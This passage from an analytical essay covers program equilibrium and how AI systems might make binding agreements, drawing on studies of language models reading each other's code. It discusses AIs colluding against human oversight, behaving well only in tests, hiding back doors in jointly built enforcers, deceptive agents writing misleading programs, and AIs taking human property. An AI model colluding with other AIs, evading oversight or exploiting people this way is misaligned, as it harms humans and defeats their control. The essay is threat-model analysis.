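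Tennenholtz's program is also fragile, because it defects if the other program differs from it by a single space. To cooperate, two AIs from different companies would have to agree on the exact text beforehand, even if their own programs would have behaved identically.

One repair is for a program to look for a proof that the other will cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, analyse a program that defects unless it can find such a proof within a fixed length. No opponent can exploit this program, provided its rules of proof never lead to a false conclusion. But two copies would seem unable to cooperate, since each must first prove that the other will.

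A theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 resolves the circularity. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. "Both copies cooperate" is such a statement, because each copy would cooperate on finding a proof of it. The two copies therefore find a proof and cooperate, provided the limit on proof length is high enough. They would also cooperate with many programs whose text was completely different.

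Duclaux and colleagues also show that this program defects against a more trusting one, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. The trusting program still cooperates. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and turns any proof into another proof of the same length, so the two must make opposite choices. The cautious program never cooperates with one that defects, so it must be the one that defects. Failing to prove that an agent will defect is therefore a poor reason to trust it if that agent cooperates only when it has proof that the other will.

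Caspar Oesterheld proposed another repair, which uses simulation. The program usually simulates the other program and copies its action. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each has a small chance of cooperating without simulating. Eventually one does, and the chain of simulations ends in cooperation.

Reading an opponent's arbitrary program is much harder than these examples suggest. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 open tournament in which programs received each other's code. The top three finishers did not use the code and played at random.

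### Language models that read code

Language models can read code much better than the programs in that tournament. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first gave models 239 Python strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct after the researchers removed comments and informative class names. It still got 84% right when they scrambled nearly every name in the code.

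The researchers then had agents based on the Chinese model Kimi K2 write their own programs. In each match, two agents submitted programs to play a ten-round game, then revised them after seeing the opponent's last program and the results. They did this ten times, and the researchers repeated each match-up ten times. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, told others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and allowed a third group to use deception wherever it helped.

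Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the agents played the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. Agents of every kind did best against the honest ones. The deceptive agents wrote misleading programs more often than the others, but did not score much higher than their opponents. The researchers also simulated a population in which successful kinds of agent spread. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones.

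These results show that models could understand and respond to each other's code, but they are weak evidence about program equilibrium. Each game lasted ten rounds, so the agents could rely on ordinary reciprocity, and they did. After the first match, their programs read the opponent's code much less. An accuracy of 88% would also fall just short of the 90% that constrained players need in Gauthier's game when they make up half the population. However, the two tasks are different, and newer models would probably do better.

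AIs may not even need to read each other's code to cooperate. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. All but the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The researchers then told the models how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Six models always defected at 0%, cooperated more as the figure rose, and always cooperated once it reached somewhere between 60 and 80%.

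The other models were less predictable. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity and not at all at 100%. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were pure noise, so a false claim of similarity might fool them. With more than two players, cooperation was much harder to achieve.

The models mostly explained their cooperation as self-interest, because a similar agent would probably make the same choice. That reasoning works between copies of one AI, or AIs with similar training. It gives an AI little reason to cooperate with humans, because the AI has less reason to think that a human will choose as it does.

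### Inspecting, building and merging minds

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligent AIs to have several ways of making agreements binding. An AI might inspect another's mind to see whether it intends to steal. An AI whose mind was too hard to read could redesign itself so that others could verify its honesty. Two AIs could also oversee the building of a third that both trust to represent their joint interests, or fuse their minds into one.

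Agents could go further than enforcing a contract by building a joint successor. Suppose one AI wants paperclips, another wants staples, and each has an even chance of winning a war. They could build a successor that spends half of all resources on each product, then hand everything over to it. Neither AI would then have a rival to rob or fear, so the successor would not need property rules to keep the peace between them. It would leave human property alone only if its goals or circumstances gave it a reason to.

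Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans could not take part in these deals. If an AI invited us to help design a new AI that both sides trusted, we could not propose a trustworthy design, or tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat us. Yudkowsky also expects a group of superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, partly because humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

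Humans might ask other AIs to check the code for them, as people who cannot read accounts rely on auditors, but then they have to trust those AIs. Duclaux and colleagues worry about this. In their simulations, agents that could see more of each other cooperated more, and in the setting they consider, cooperation means colluding against human oversight. Human overseers may therefore want to read AIs while preventing the AIs from reading each other.

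Assadi doubts that AIs will be able to bind each other so well. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so sharing their code proves much less than it would for a short program. If AIs jointly built an enforcer, which he calls a treaty bot, one party could hide a back door in it during construction, and a less capable party might not find it. Rational agents may also want to keep secrets, because an AI that let a rival inspect its mind could prove its honesty but might also reveal its weaknesses.

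The back doors are a serious problem even in theory. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always change what its program does without changing what the other player sees, the equilibria are the same as if neither could see the other's program (leaving aside players who choose programs at random). In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both players then defect. Testing an AI instead of reading its program deters cheating only if the AI can't tell tests from real situations. Otherwise, it could behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

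Assadi is also sceptical about merging. He said on AXRP that he saw no use for averaging the weights of two models, and that nobody did it in practice. Developers do sometimes average different versions of the same model, but AIs can combine their goals without averaging, just by agreeing on what a successor should pursue. Assadi found simulation more useful, since anyone starting a business would like to simulate a prospective partner in a thousand situations to see whether the partner ever commits fraud.

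Filan pointed out that AIs are much easier to study than people, because developers can record all of a model's training data and look at every artificial neuron in it. Assadi agreed that researchers understood AIs better than they understood brains. By late 2026, researchers could work out what many parts of a language model respond to, and sometimes change its behaviour by adjusting those parts, but they could not establish by examining a model that it would keep a promise in a situation it had never met.

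This supports Assadi's claim about present networks, but the claim may not hold for AIs that design their successors to be readable. Imperfect coordination among AIs is also not enough to keep humans safe. In the earlier example, an AI with ten periods of strength left gained by robbing humans as long as it was at least 86% sure that other AIs would not later rob it. An inspection that was right nine times out of ten could make it that sure.

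Assadi's argument is stronger if AIs cannot inspect each other at all. They would have to judge each other by past conduct, and robbing humans might count against an AI. This could give human owners some protection even if humans had no part in the AIs' agreements.

### Who would promise to protect the weak

Agents can make binding promises to the weak as well as to the strong. An AI could make itself unable to take human property, or build a successor that would never take it. The important question is whether, and when, it would gain by doing this.

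Two AIs that could each destroy the other's factories would both gain by binding themselves not to. They could also protect their savings against future AIs by building the same commitment into every successor. The commitment binds even a generation that everyone knows will be the last, so property could survive among AIs where the chain of generations would otherwise have collapsed. An AI might still fear newer systems built by someone who had not joined the agreement. But as long as the agreement protects AIs because they are AIs, each member can rob humans without weakening its own protection.

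A strong agent has reason to make a binding promise to weaker ones while it wants something from them that they would not otherwise provide. The neighbour gains from its promise because the farmer plants more. An AI might make a similar promise to people who were deciding whether to invest in a mine or a power station. The motive disappears once AIs can build mines and power stations themselves or no longer need them. An AI that foresaw that date could set the promise to expire then, unless people refused to invest on those terms.

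Humans have more bargaining power while they can still stop AIs from becoming stronger. If they could win a contest with AIs now but expect to lose one later, they are like the declining strong agent. If the AIs could bind themselves to leave humans a large enough share permanently, both sides would gain by avoiding a fight. The AIs would have this reason to bind themselves only before power shifts, because afterwards humans would have nothing to threaten them with.

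An AI that cares about people could also protect them through how it treats other AIs. Glass's tournament includes a strategy of this kind, called Chivalry. In each round, one player reads a short description of another's strategy, then either splits 60 equally with that player or keeps it all. A language model determines the first player's choice from the descriptions of both strategies. Every strategy plays every other in both roles, so no player is permanently weak, but some share with everyone and never retaliate. Chivalry protects these players by treating each opponent as that opponent would treat someone who always shares.

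A rival strategy takes from anyone who shares with exploiters, including unconditional sharers, who share with everyone. When Glass simulated strong selection from 2,000 random starting mixes of nine strategies, the unconditional sharers almost disappeared in about 80% of cases. In the other 20%, both they and Chivalry survived. To succeed, Chivalry generally had to start out much more common than its rival.

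With Glass's payoffs, each protector could deter an exploiter from robbing up to five harmless players, because the exploiter would lose about five times as much from one protector refusing to share as it gained from each robbery. A minority of AIs that cared about humans might likewise protect us if the other AIs needed their cooperation. But they would have to insist on this before the others bound themselves to cooperate without them. Unlike the unconditional sharers, human owners might have nothing to give, so their protectors would need a reason to care about them.

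Human owners can demand binding promises while AIs still depend on them or fear them, but at that stage they cannot check whether an AI has really bound itself. Better tools for reading and constraining AIs may arrive only after the AIs have stopped needing anything from humans. A promise would also have to bind AIs that do not yet exist, and humans may have no part in building them.
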